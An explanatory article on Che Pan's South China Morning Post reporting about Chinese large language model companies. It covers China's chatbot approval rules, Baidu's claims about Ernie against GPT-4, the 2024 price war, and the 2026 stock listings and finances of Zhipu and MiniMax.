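# Che Pan's reporting on Chinese AI companies and their large language models

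## Che Pan's beat and China's rules for AI chatbots

Che Pan is a technology reporter in Beijing who wrote about China's semiconductor industry and artificial intelligence companies for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper. A smaller part of his work covers the companies that build large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to process and produce language. He reported on these companies' claims to match US rivals such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and on their prospects in China's closely regulated market.

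Pan joined the SCMP in 2020 and focuses on semiconductors and AI, according to the biography on the paper's feed of his articles. Before that he covered China's economy at Caixin, a Beijing business-news group. He has a master's degree in financial regulation and risk management from Sciences Po in Paris. By December 2024, when he wrote a briefing on the chip sector, the SCMP was calling him a senior reporter. By 2026 he was sharing credits on wire reports. *DeepSeek Previews AI Model to Run on Huawei Chips*, credited to Baptista, Wang and Pan, covered a model launch by DeepSeek, which he had written about at the SCMP.

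The feed lists fifty articles under his name, alone or with colleagues, from 12 September 2024 to 30 January 2025. Forty-four are about chips, broadly defined to include export controls, data centres, the Chinese antitrust case against the US chip designer Nvidia and the sales prospects of a Huawei phone with a modest processor. Three are about a Xiaomi sports car, the launch of the same Huawei phone and Tesla's driver-assistance software. The other three are about developers of language models. "China's crowded and closed generative AI market is facing a shakeout, analysts say" appeared on 1 November 2024, and two articles on the start-up DeepSeek appeared on 28 January 2025.

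Three is a generous count, because one of the DeepSeek articles is about what the company's success means for Nvidia and could equally be counted as chip coverage. Pan wrote both DeepSeek articles with colleagues and only the November article alone. None of the fifty articles reports the release of a model, and the two on DeepSeek came out the day after Nvidia's shares had fallen 17 per cent, when DeepSeek was already world news.

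Readers can't use this list to find out when a Chinese model appeared or how it scored, and a model's absence from it doesn't mean the model was unimportant. Pan's articles are a much better record of the hardware that the model companies depend on than of the models themselves. In October 2024 he reported that Chinese authorities had informally advised companies to prefer domestic AI chips to Nvidia's, and that experts feared a glut of AI data centres, with more than 250 built or under construction by that June. The sample also covers a short period, and it probably contains more chip stories than usual because Washington was adding 140 Chinese organisations to a trade blacklist during those months. It leaves out his first four years at the paper and his March 2024 article on the search company Baidu, one of his more useful pieces on language models.

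### The terms and the companies

A model processes and generates text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and developers charge for its use by the token. Fortune (2024) equated 1,000 ChatGPT tokens with about 750 English words. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their total is the usual measure of its size. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* lists Alibaba's largest model, Qwen3.8-Max, as having 2.4 trillion parameters, with only 95 billion active at any one time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models.

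Customers can use a model through an API, a paid interface that sends requests from their software to the developer's computers, where the model runs. If the model is open-weight, anyone may instead download its parameters and run it themselves. News reports often call open-weight models open-source.

Seven companies recur in the coverage of Chinese models:

- Baidu, China's leading search company, makes the Ernie models and the chatbot Ernie Bot. It began with a closed-model strategy and, as Stanford HAI noted, later released the weights of some flagship models.
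- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models, many of them open-weight.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the models behind it.
- Moonshot AI is a start-up whose models and chatbot go by the name Kimi.
- Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* describes it as a spin-off from Tsinghua University, established in 2019.
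- MiniMax is a start-up that, like Zhipu, now has shares on the stock market.
- DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, belongs to the investment firm High-Flyer Capital Management.

Alibaba also owns the South China Morning Post. Pan's March 2024 article on Baidu discloses this in its last paragraph, in a sentence about Chinese companies promoting their own AI products. The newspaper's owner therefore competes directly with the company the article covers.

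Besides developing Qwen, Alibaba has put billions into at least five of the leading generative AI start-ups, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. Caixin Global (2025), the English-language service of Pan's former employer, found that the big technology groups had backed most of the prominent start-ups, including Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. Alibaba has a stake in nearly every company on the list, as maker, investor or rival.

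Alibaba's ownership of the newspaper is a reason to look for the disclosure, but it doesn't prove that the coverage is slanted. The Baidu article mentions that users had criticised Baidu's claims for its models. It also lists Alibaba among the companies whose products avoid politically sensitive questions, which is unflattering to the newspaper's owner.

### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

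The steering has a legal basis. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, and on 10 July it issued the final version with six other government bodies. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August. Before then, on 31 July, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, saying they lacked the permits to operate in China, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* by 解 and 赵 (2023), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun.

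The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services offered through an API. They exempt companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Article 17 also requires providers of covered services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not define the phrase, but the developers of the first general chatbots all went through the process.

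The assessment's criteria come partly from the Measures. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids violence, obscenity, ethnic hatred, false information, and content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. DW's *China* gave the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown as an example of a tightly controlled subject. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information.

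In February 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued more detailed criteria. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sets requirements for the training text, the model and the provider's safety measures, and providers use it to assess their own services. Unlike the October 2023 draft, the final text includes a clause on the security of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. That clause extended the chatbot rules to a developer's choice of chips, which is Pan's main subject.

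After the assessment, the provider applies to the cyberspace office of its province or city. Mok's *Shanghai Municipal Cyberspace Administration, Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing* (2024), for instance, summarises the procedure that Shanghai's office announced on 30 April 2024. The local office then passes the application to the national level. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes how the city recommended a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant, which several national authorities, including the CAC, then reviewed and cleared.

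The CAC then puts the service on a public list. The first list came out on 2 April 2024 and, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024), gave each model's name, the company filing it, its territory and its registration number.

An app that just calls a model already on the list, through an API or otherwise, registers only with the local office. Whether or not an app qualifies for this shorter process, its provider has to show users which model it runs on and the number it is registered under, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

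Chinese officials call this process "filing", but "approval", the word newspapers use, is more accurate because companies need clearance before they can release a product. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, China, unlike other countries, requires companies to submit security assessments and obtain clearance before a mass-market release. Supervision continues after the launch. Providers must stop illegal output when they find it, retrain the model to correct it and report the matter. Inspectors may ask them to explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend the service.

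### The first approvals and the register since

Pan seems to have written no article on the approvals. The SCMP's stories about them are by Ben Jiang, a colleague in Beijing. Jiang reported in *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* that on 31 August 2023 Baidu, Zhipu, the AI company SenseTime and Baichuan, a start-up backed by the internet group Tencent, announced government approval and took the "invite-only" or "beta testing" labels off their chatbots. Baidu had first released Ernie in March, so the general public waited more than five months for it. Robin Li, Baidu's founder, said that opening the chatbot to hundreds of millions of internet users would improve the underlying model through their feedback, so the wait may have delayed those improvements.

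MiniMax also confirmed that it had approval, while ByteDance opened its chatbot without commenting, The Edge Singapore reported. On the news, Baidu's shares rose by as much as 4.8 per cent in Hong Kong and SenseTime's by as much as 7.3 per cent. The first batch had eight models. In January 2024 the authorities approved another 14 models and enterprise applications. Jiang (2024), in *China approves 14 large language models and enterprise applications*, observed that some of these served particular industries, whereas earlier batches had consisted of general models.

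The register has grown quickly since. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024, taken from a report by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for 2025. The latest count, to 31 October 2026, is in the CAC's notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

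| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 8 | – | MERICS |
| December 2023 | 64 | – | Cui |
| August 2024 | 188 | – | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | – | Cui |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The pace of filing increased during 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), 48 services completed national filing in January and February, and 133 did in September and October. These figures count products, not companies able to train a leading model. For example, the Mercedes-Benz assistant has its own entry, although it runs on a ByteDance model.

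### A closed market

Pan described the effect of these rules in a March 2024 South China Morning Post article, which was mainly about Baidu's claim to have beaten OpenAI at Chinese verse. He wrote that "protectionist and censorship policies" largely shielded the domestic market by keeping out "non-vetted" AI products, which left a billion internet users to Baidu and companies like it. He added that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were not officially available in mainland China or Hong Kong, though Microsoft was promoting its Copilot assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in the region. The headline of his November 2024 article on the coming shakeout also uses the word "closed".

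This accurately describes what an ordinary user could openly sign up for. Article 20 of the Measures provides for "technical measures" against foreign services that do not comply, which in practice means blocking them. But access was not completely "closed". Some of the people Jiang wrote about in August 2023 were content to keep using ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

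Business customers had more choice than consumers. Jiang reported in *Baidu teases Ernie 4 large language model* that, a week after the first approvals, Baidu's cloud platform was offering 42 models from China and abroad, including Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Flan. Those customers could build on a US model, but any chatbot they opened to the public would need its own clearance.

Foreign brands can get that clearance too, as Mercedes-Benz did in November 2025. *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), from the business-news outlet Yicai, repeated the CAC's latest count. Eleven days earlier, Yicai had reported that Apple's AI service, Apple Intelligence, had completed its filing for tablets and laptops. Pan's qualifier, "non-vetted", therefore describes the market more accurately than his headline.

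## Baidu's claim that Ernie beat GPT-4, 2023 to March 2024

Baidu was the first major Chinese technology company to offer a service like ChatGPT, and for a year afterwards its founder and chief executive, Robin Li, kept publicly comparing Ernie with OpenAI's models. Pan covered three of these comparisons, made at the launch of Ernie Bot in March 2023, at the release of Ernie 4 that October and in a television interview in March 2024. Over that year Li went from calling Ernie "two months behind" ChatGPT to saying that it beat OpenAI's more advanced GPT-4, at least in Chinese.

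### From a recorded launch to a claim of parity

Li presented Ernie Bot in a half-hour talk in Beijing on 16 March 2023. Feng and Pan (2023) reported in *Baidu unveils China’s answer to ChatGPT with no live preview* that he used PowerPoint slides and recordings of the bot at work instead of demonstrating it live. The slides showed it writing company slogans, solving maths problems and generating audio and video. Only selected users got access. Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell as much as 10 per cent while Li was speaking and closed 6.4 per cent down. They had gained 15 per cent a month earlier on the news that Baidu was working on a rival to ChatGPT.

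The fall reflected investors' expectations more than the quality of the model, which hardly any of them could have tried. The wider market was also declining that day, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4 the day before. Feng and Pan pointed out that Google had also used a recorded demonstration for its chatbot Bard in February, and that a factual error by Bard had helped to cut US$100 billion from the value of Google's parent company. Baidu therefore had good reason to avoid a live demonstration, but a recording lets the developer choose which answers the audience sees.

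Li made the "two months" remark to the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr later that March. He then said that closing the gap could take anywhere from a short period to "forever", according to the South China Morning Post, which also reported on two outside tests in 2023. The Xinhua Institute, a think tank affiliated with the state news agency, ranked Ernie Bot first among the Chinese chatbots but behind both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the model that powered the original ChatGPT. The institute warned that constraints on its test might have made the results somewhat subjective. Clue, a Chinese website that follows AI research, ranked the security company Qihoo 360 first among Chinese developers and the voice-recognition company iFlytek second, both also behind the OpenAI models.

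In June, Baidu announced that its new model, Ernie 3.5, had surpassed GPT-3.5 in general ability and GPT-4 in several Chinese-language skills. It cited a test by the state-run newspaper China Science Daily. The South China Morning Post's *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5* named two of the benchmarks, AGIEval and C-Eval. AGIEval consists of standardised exams written for people, and C-Eval is a Chinese set of thousands of multiple-choice questions in 52 disciplines.

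This was Baidu's best-documented claim that year, because the company named a tester and public benchmarks that others could run. It was also selective. IBTimes UK's *Baidu's Ernie Bot makes significant strides, beats ChatGPT on key tests* mentioned another benchmark, developed by a group of US universities, on which Ernie 3.5 scored below both ChatGPT and GPT-4. A multiple-choice exam also can't measure how well a chatbot writes, and writing is a large part of what people use chatbots for.

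Li unveiled Ernie 4 on 17 October 2023. Pan (2023), in *Baidu says AI chatbot Ernie now matches OpenAI’s GPT-4*, quoted him as saying that its general abilities were "by no means inferior compared to GPT-4". Bloomberg's version, in Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023), was that Ernie "is not inferior in any respect". These are presumably two translations of one Chinese sentence, but they differ in meaning. Pan's version is about overall parity, while Bloomberg's would be false if Ernie did worse at even one task.

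This time Li questioned the bot live, asking about buying property, giving it maths problems and having it write a novel set in the world of ancient martial arts. A live demonstration was better evidence than a recording, but Baidu still chose the questions, and neither Pan nor Bloomberg reported GPT-4 answering the same ones. Baidu's shares fell by about 1.5 per cent. The AI news site The Decoder, citing Reuters, attributed the cautious reception to analysts who had probably hoped for a bigger improvement over Ernie 3.5.

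Pan also reported that Ernie Bot shut down the conversation and suggested other topics when users raised subjects that are sensitive in China. He connected this with the government's rules for AI-generated content, including a proposal that week to block any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the material was illegal. This behaviour counts against the broader version of Baidu's claim, because users who wanted answers on those subjects would have found Ernie inferior in at least that respect.

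By then, Chinese companies had released more than 100 large language models that year, by Pan's count, and Baidu was not the only one to compare its model with OpenAI's. iFlytek's chairman had promised in May that his chatbot would catch up with ChatGPT by the end of October, and in October the company announced that its Spark 3.0 model had beaten GPT-3.5 in Chinese. Cao wrote that story, *iFlytek says its large language model outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese*. Pan's own articles from 2023 and 2024 on developers' claims to match OpenAI seem to cover only Baidu.

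### The poetry interview

On 9 March 2024, a week before Ernie's first anniversary, the state broadcaster China Central Television showed an hour-long programme with Li. Pan reported Li's claim that Ernie 4 did better than GPT-4 at Chinese-language tasks in *Baidu CEO says its AI model bests OpenAI’s GPT-4*. Li's one example was the *qinyuanchun*, which Pan described as a Tang dynasty verse form with 114 characters and a metre that uses doubled-up tones. Li said that many models can write poetry, but one asked for a *qinyuanchun* "will be confused".

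Pan attributed the claim to Li in both the headline and the first sentence, but the first sentence does so only at the end, after stating that Ernie 4 "has outperformed" its US peers. A hurried reader could therefore mistake the claim for a finding. The article doesn't include a poem by either model or say how Baidu compared them.

Pan wrote that Baidu had repeatedly said over the previous year that its AI matched or surpassed OpenAI's. He mentioned the online criticism of those claims but didn't quote any critics. Li told the interviewer that he wasn't angry with people who saw a large gap between Ernie and GPT, and that he hoped to "change these views" within a year. Li also predicted that programmers would become obsolete because anyone who could talk would be able to program.

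The interview came soon after OpenAI introduced Sora, a tool that makes video from a written description. Pan wrote that Sora had added to anxiety in China's AI industry about falling behind the United States. A lead in classical verse didn't address that worry, since Sora was an advance in a different kind of AI.

The South China Morning Post article also reports that Li said Ernie Bot had passed 100 million users in 2023, up from the 45 million Baidu had announced in October. This growth shows demand for a chatbot, but it is weak evidence that Ernie was better than ChatGPT, because most of those users couldn't officially get ChatGPT. According to the article, Baidu had charged 59.9 yuan (US$8.33) a month since November for the version that ran on Ernie 4.

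Revenue from generative AI and related businesses came to 656 million yuan in the last quarter of 2023. Pan gave this as about 7.8 per cent of Baidu's cloud revenue of 8.6 billion yuan and 1.8 per cent of its total revenue of 35 billion. (On those amounts the shares should be 7.6 and 1.9 per cent, a trivial difference.)

At 59.9 yuan each, 656 million yuan would cover about 11 million monthly subscriptions. The paid version was on sale for at most two months of the quarter, so even if all of that revenue had come from subscriptions, only about 5.5 million people, or roughly one user in eighteen, could have paid for both months. The true figure was probably much lower, because the 656 million yuan also included Baidu's other generative AI business. A year after its launch, Ernie contributed very little to the company's income despite its very large audience.

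### What one verse form can prove

The *qinyuanchun* is useful as a test because a short program could check a poem's form without any judgment of taste. The form fixes the length and the pattern of tones, so the program would only need to count the characters and look up each one's tone. If Ernie 4 got the pattern right and GPT-4 didn't, Li's example was correct on that narrow point.

The example is weak evidence of general ability. A poem can follow the metre perfectly and still be bad, and skill at one verse form is little evidence that a model can summarise a contract or find the error in a calculation. The example also came from the developer, which could have picked a favourable one. If two models are equally good and each is as likely as the other to win any given task, a developer who tries ten tasks has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning at least one (1 − (½)^10), and can mention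 that one on television. Nothing suggests that Baidu did this, but Li's account gave viewers no way to rule it out.

A fair comparison needs four things:

- **A task set fixed in advance.** The tester has to settle on the tasks before seeing any results, and the tasks have to cover the ability in question. "Chinese-language tasks" would include translation, summaries and factual questions as well as verse.
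- **The same prompts.** Each model gets identical wording and the same number of attempts. Pan's article names the two models but gives no prompts.
- **Blind judging.** Metre needs no judge, but quality does, and the judges shouldn't know which model wrote which poem.
- **An outside tester.** Li runs the company that sells Ernie.

Pan could have done some of this testing himself. Ernie 4 was on sale and Microsoft's Copilot ran on GPT-4, so he could have asked each for ten poems with the same prompt and counted the characters. That would have been a modest check on Li's example, and an imperfect one because Copilot may not have behaved exactly like GPT-4. A broad set of tasks and a panel of blind judges would have been too much for a short news story. Pan's newspaper was also owned by Alibaba, so it would not have been a neutral tester.

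The University of Hong Kong (HKU) Business School's *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models* was a broader test of models of that generation. It covers 14 models in Chinese and 16 in English, on dozens of sub-tasks that include free questions, summaries, translation, reasoning and role-play. Both people and language models judged the answers. The Standard's *HKU says Baidu AI good for Chinese* reported that Ernie Bot 4 came first in Chinese with 74.58 points, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo (a later version of GPT-4) and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen 2. In English, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly ahead and was the only model to score above 80.

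These results support Li's claim about Chinese far better than his poem did. They also weaken the October claim that Ernie equaled GPT-4 overall, because Ernie clearly trailed in English. Li's narrower claim of March 2024 was probably right, though neither he nor the article gave much reason to believe it.

### Ernie in late 2026

Baidu has since released Ernie 4.5, 5.0, 5.1 and, in November 2026, the first versions of 5.5. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes a model with 280 billion parameters, of which 14 billion are active for each token. The model is open-weight, although Li used to call open-source AI a "wealth trap", according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026).

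The company still publishes its own scores, but they are easier to check than a remark about poetry. It reported 93.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 82.3 on the programming benchmark HumanEval+. ChinaTechNews noted that the model beat a comparable DeepSeek model at programming and fell slightly behind it on a test of factual accuracy. A version with further training, Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, followed on 11 November. Outside developers could use it straight away, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). The state news agency's website, 新华网, described the preview's benchmark results only as "competitive" in *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026).

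The best-known outside ranking is Arena, formerly LMArena, where users compare answers without knowing which models wrote them and a formula turns their votes into a score. This meets the requirement of blind judging by outsiders, though the users choose the questions. On 15 January 2026, Ernie 5.0 ranked eighth overall and first among Chinese models with 1,460 points, about level with OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*. It ranked second in mathematics. At the end of April, Ernie 5.1 entered the ranking in 13th place, again ahead of every other Chinese model.

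By November it had lost that lead. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of the ranking for 16 to 22 November, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points. The highest Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488, so every Ernie model ranked lower. The 39-point gap is smaller than the ranks suggest. On the usual Elo scale, which Arena's scores follow, it means that voters would prefer the Google model to Kimi K3 in about 56 of every 100 direct comparisons. According to the summary, the votes measure what users like, not absolute ability.

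Ernie has done worse on fixed tests than in user votes. Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*, using data from March 2026, lists a score of 29.1 for an early version of Ernie 5.0 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the index with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. The company's newer index has no score for that Ernie model because it lacks a public API, according to Artificial Analysis' *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Previewの知能、性能、料金の分析*.

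## Price cuts and the forecast of a shakeout, from 2024

Baidu charged the public a monthly fee for its best version of Ernie. In May 2024, Chinese developers slashed the per-token prices they charged businesses for API access. Less than six months later, Pan reported a forecast that the cost of building large models would drive smaller developers out of the market.

### The price war of May 2024

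DeepSeek set off the price war early in the month with its low-priced V2 model. ByteDance then offered a Doubao model at 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens, less than most competitors charged. A week later, Alibaba cut the prices of nine Qwen models by up to 97 per cent. The price of Qwen-Long, its model for long documents, fell from 0.02 yuan to 0.0005 yuan per 1,000 tokens. Within hours, Baidu made two of its lighter models, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite, free. Pan's colleague Kelly Le wrote the South China Morning Post's main report on the cuts, *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China’s AI market*.

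A company sending Qwen-Long 10 million tokens a day would have paid 200 yuan a day at the old price and 5 yuan at the new one. Its annual bill would have fallen from 73,000 yuan to 1,825 yuan.

Competition must explain at least the timing of Alibaba's 97 per cent price cut, because the cost of running a model doesn't fall that much in the week after a rival's launch. Either Alibaba's old price was far above its costs or the new one was below them. Baidu charged nothing for its two models, which was below cost however efficient they were. Both companies could hope to earn the money back from customers who also rented storage and computing from them. A start-up with little to sell except its model could not, and Le's headline mentioned the pressure on start-ups.

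### Pan's article of 1 November 2024

Pan's *China’s crowded and closed generative AI market is facing a shakeout* was based on a conference held the day before. Pan wrote that at least 100 large language models were competing for attention and revenue in China, and that analysts expected the market to consolidate.

The main analyst quoted was Su Lian Jye, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, who gave two reasons to expect a shakeout. The models were so alike that people in the industry had spent the year debating whether the market would become saturated. Large models were also getting more expensive to develop, because each needs thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the computing. Su expected this cost to push out smaller companies: "The list of companies capable of continuing this expensive undertaking will become shorter."

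Pan inferred that China's AI start-ups would turn from basic research to applications that earn money, setting them apart from their US counterparts. He also wrote that the contest between the two countries over chips and AI was separating their technology industries.

Tech Edition's *China’s AI market braces for consolidation amid high competition* reports that Wang Shen, Omdia's principal analyst for data centres, expected two separate supply chains, one mainly for Chinese customers and the other for the United States and the rest of the world. Wang thought that a home market of 1.4 billion people could support many Chinese companies. Su expected a shakeout among China's AI chip start-ups too, one of which, the GPU designer Xiangdixian, had closed that September for lack of money.

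Su and Wang worked for the same firm, so the forecast had less independent support than the headline's "analysts say" suggests. Su also did not say when the shakeout would happen or how many would survive it, so the forecast is hard to prove wrong. The Japan Times (2023) had already reported in September 2023 that investors thought a shakeout was imminent. At that time, the brokerage CLSA counted at least 130 Chinese models. By May 2024 the government estimated that there were more than 200, according to Le, so Pan's "at least 100" was correct but very low.

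Between September 2024 and January 2025, Pan seems to have written nothing else about the funding or business of Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax. His colleagues, mainly Ben Jiang and Xinmei Shen, covered much of what happened next.

### Departures and new entrants

Within three months of Su's forecast that smaller companies would give up the most expensive work, 01.AI became the first to do so. In January 2025 its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, announced that it would stop training trillion-parameter models from scratch and concentrate on smaller, faster ones that it could sell. TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China’s AI models* (2025) lists 01.AI as one of China's six leading model start-ups, along with Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun. Lee expected only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to remain as major developers.

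Lee had just taken his own company out of the race and had some reason to think that others would follow. But a year later, in February 2026, the trade press was still making a similar prediction. DIGITIMES's *China's AI model race tightens into a three-way contest* described an industry moving from dozens of competing models towards consolidation as computing, capital and specialist staff became more expensive.

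Meanwhile, large companies from other industries were entering the field. Meituan, best known for food delivery, released LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) put its size at 1.6 trillion parameters, on a par with DeepSeek's latest flagship. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, has its own MiMo models. In October, Osawa's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* counted three newcomers from elsewhere in the technology industry and likened this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all developing language models from scratch.

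Su was right that training a large model costs too much for many start-ups, but so far wrong about how long the list would be, because Meituan and Xiaomi can pay for training out of their other businesses. Lee's list of three has also been wrong so far. It left out Moonshot, which had the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena in November 2026.

The number of registered products is a poor test of the forecast, though commentators often use it. It could keep rising even if only three companies were still training large models. An opinion column in the Deccan Herald, *China’s AI dragons risk choking each other*, cited more than 3,700 registered generative AI tools in April 2025, with 250 to 300 more every month. Qian, in *China’s AI Landscape*, examined more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. Both totals are much larger than the Cyberspace Administration's list of nationally filed services,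 which also counts products, because they draw on a wider set of registrations.

### Zhipu and MiniMax on the stock market

Two of the six start-ups went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) reports that Zhipu raised US$558 million by selling shares at HK$116.2 each. In June the share price reached HK$2,980, more than 25 times the offer price, and the company's value passed HK$1 trillion (about US$128 billion). Dina attributed part of the rally to the opening left for rivals by the shutdown of Fable 5, a new model from the US company Anthropic.

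MiniMax sold its shares at HK$165, and they closed their first day at HK$345. They were still at HK$314 in late August, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). They fell below the offer price on 22 October, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026).

On 27 November Zhipu was trading at HK$350.4 and MiniMax at HK$111.2, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股国产大模型双雄联袂走强 智谱、MINIMAX-W盘中均大涨超18%* (2026). Unless Zhipu had split its shares in the meantime, they had lost 88 per cent of their peak value but were still worth three times their offer price. MiniMax's shares were a third below their offer price. Both stocks had risen more than 18 per cent that day, and MiniMax rose another 17 per cent on 4 December, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026). Such large daily moves make share prices a poor guide to whether a company will survive.

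The accounts are more informative. The figures below for Zhipu come from 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), and those for MiniMax come from 钛媒体's *MiniMax’s Enterprise Revenue Surges as Model Companies Chase Sustainable Scale* (2026). Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, such as computing, but before research costs.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
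|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 950 million yuan | US$117 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 400% | 283% |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.8% |
| Net loss | 2.07 billion yuan | US$358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.96 billion yuan | US$293 million |
| Adjusted loss per 1 of revenue | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) led with Zhipu's net loss, which had shrunk from 2.36 billion yuan a year earlier, while 虎嗅网 stressed the adjusted loss, which had grown from 1.75 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out share awards to staff and changes in the book value of financial instruments, so it better reflects how much the business itself was losing.

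Zhipu spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development in those six months, 2.2 times its revenue. At that rate, the US$558 million from its listing would last less than a year. In June the company was considering a second share sale to raise several billion US dollars, according to Dina. Raising the same amount at the November price would have meant selling about six times as many shares as at that day's close of HK$2,174.

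However, Zhipu's sales were growing quickly enough that they could cover much more of its research spending. Its managers said that August revenue from its API platform was equivalent to US$1.6 billion a year. 虎嗅网 calculated that this was about 900 million yuan for the month, nearly as much as the company's total revenue for the first half. If the platform's gross margin stayed at its first-half level of 24.6 per cent, the gross profit on August's sales would have covered about three-fifths of a month's research spending, against 12 per cent in the first half. But the August figure covers only one month and comes from the company itself, and research costs are probably rising too.

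The listings gave Zhipu and MiniMax more time, which makes an early shakeout less likely. Neither company's revenue from customers covered its research, so both still depended on investors. StepFun, another of the six, has not yet listed. Its listing came to a halt in December 2026.

### Applications or research

The forecast that start-ups would turn from research to applications has proved less accurate than the forecast of consolidation. 01.AI made roughly that shift, but Zhipu did close to the opposite. Installing models on clients' own systems, often as tailored projects, brought in 13.5 per cent of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 84.8 per cent a year earlier. The other 86.5 per cent came from selling access to its models, with programming tasks driving much of the demand. Jiang (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, reported in July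 that the company was putting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, ahead of quick profits.

MiniMax made a similar shift. Its API platform and other services for businesses brought in US$73.9 million, or 63 per cent of revenue, up from about a third a year earlier. Both companies pursued revenue, as Pan's article predicted, but they earned it by selling the models themselves, which gave them a commercial reason to keep training better ones. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, described developers continuing to develop very large models that June, helped by lower costs and eager investors.

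Most of this spending goes on developing products, so it isn't "basic research" in the strict sense. If Pan's sources meant open-ended science, the accounts don't show whether they were right.

The shift to applications is clearer among the big technology groups. Digital Today reported that in May 2026 ByteDance introduced Doubao subscriptions at 68 to 500 yuan a month. It also quoted the JPMorgan analyst Alex Yao as saying that real work needs a model like a competent master's graduate, not an Einstein. Executives and investors told Shen, in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, that China was ahead in getting AI applications to ordinary users. The big groups could afford to work on both applications and models, and Alibaba and ByteDance kept developing models.

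### Cheaper tokens in 2025 and 2026

Prices kept falling after the first price war. In September 2025 DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half when it released an experimental model that needs less computing to handle long texts. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) covers a broader round of cuts in May and June 2026. Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo V2.5 model by 99 per cent, and DeepSeek also lowered its prices. Tencent cut the price of one of its own models by nearly 70 per cent, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series, and Alibaba offered its newest Qwen model at half price during a summer sale.

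Analysts gave Jiang two explanations for the price cuts: falling costs and the narrowing gap between models. Su's 2024 forecast of a shakeout was also based on that narrowing gap. As Su expected, similar models have made competition harsher, but so far this has lowered prices more than it has reduced the number of competitors.

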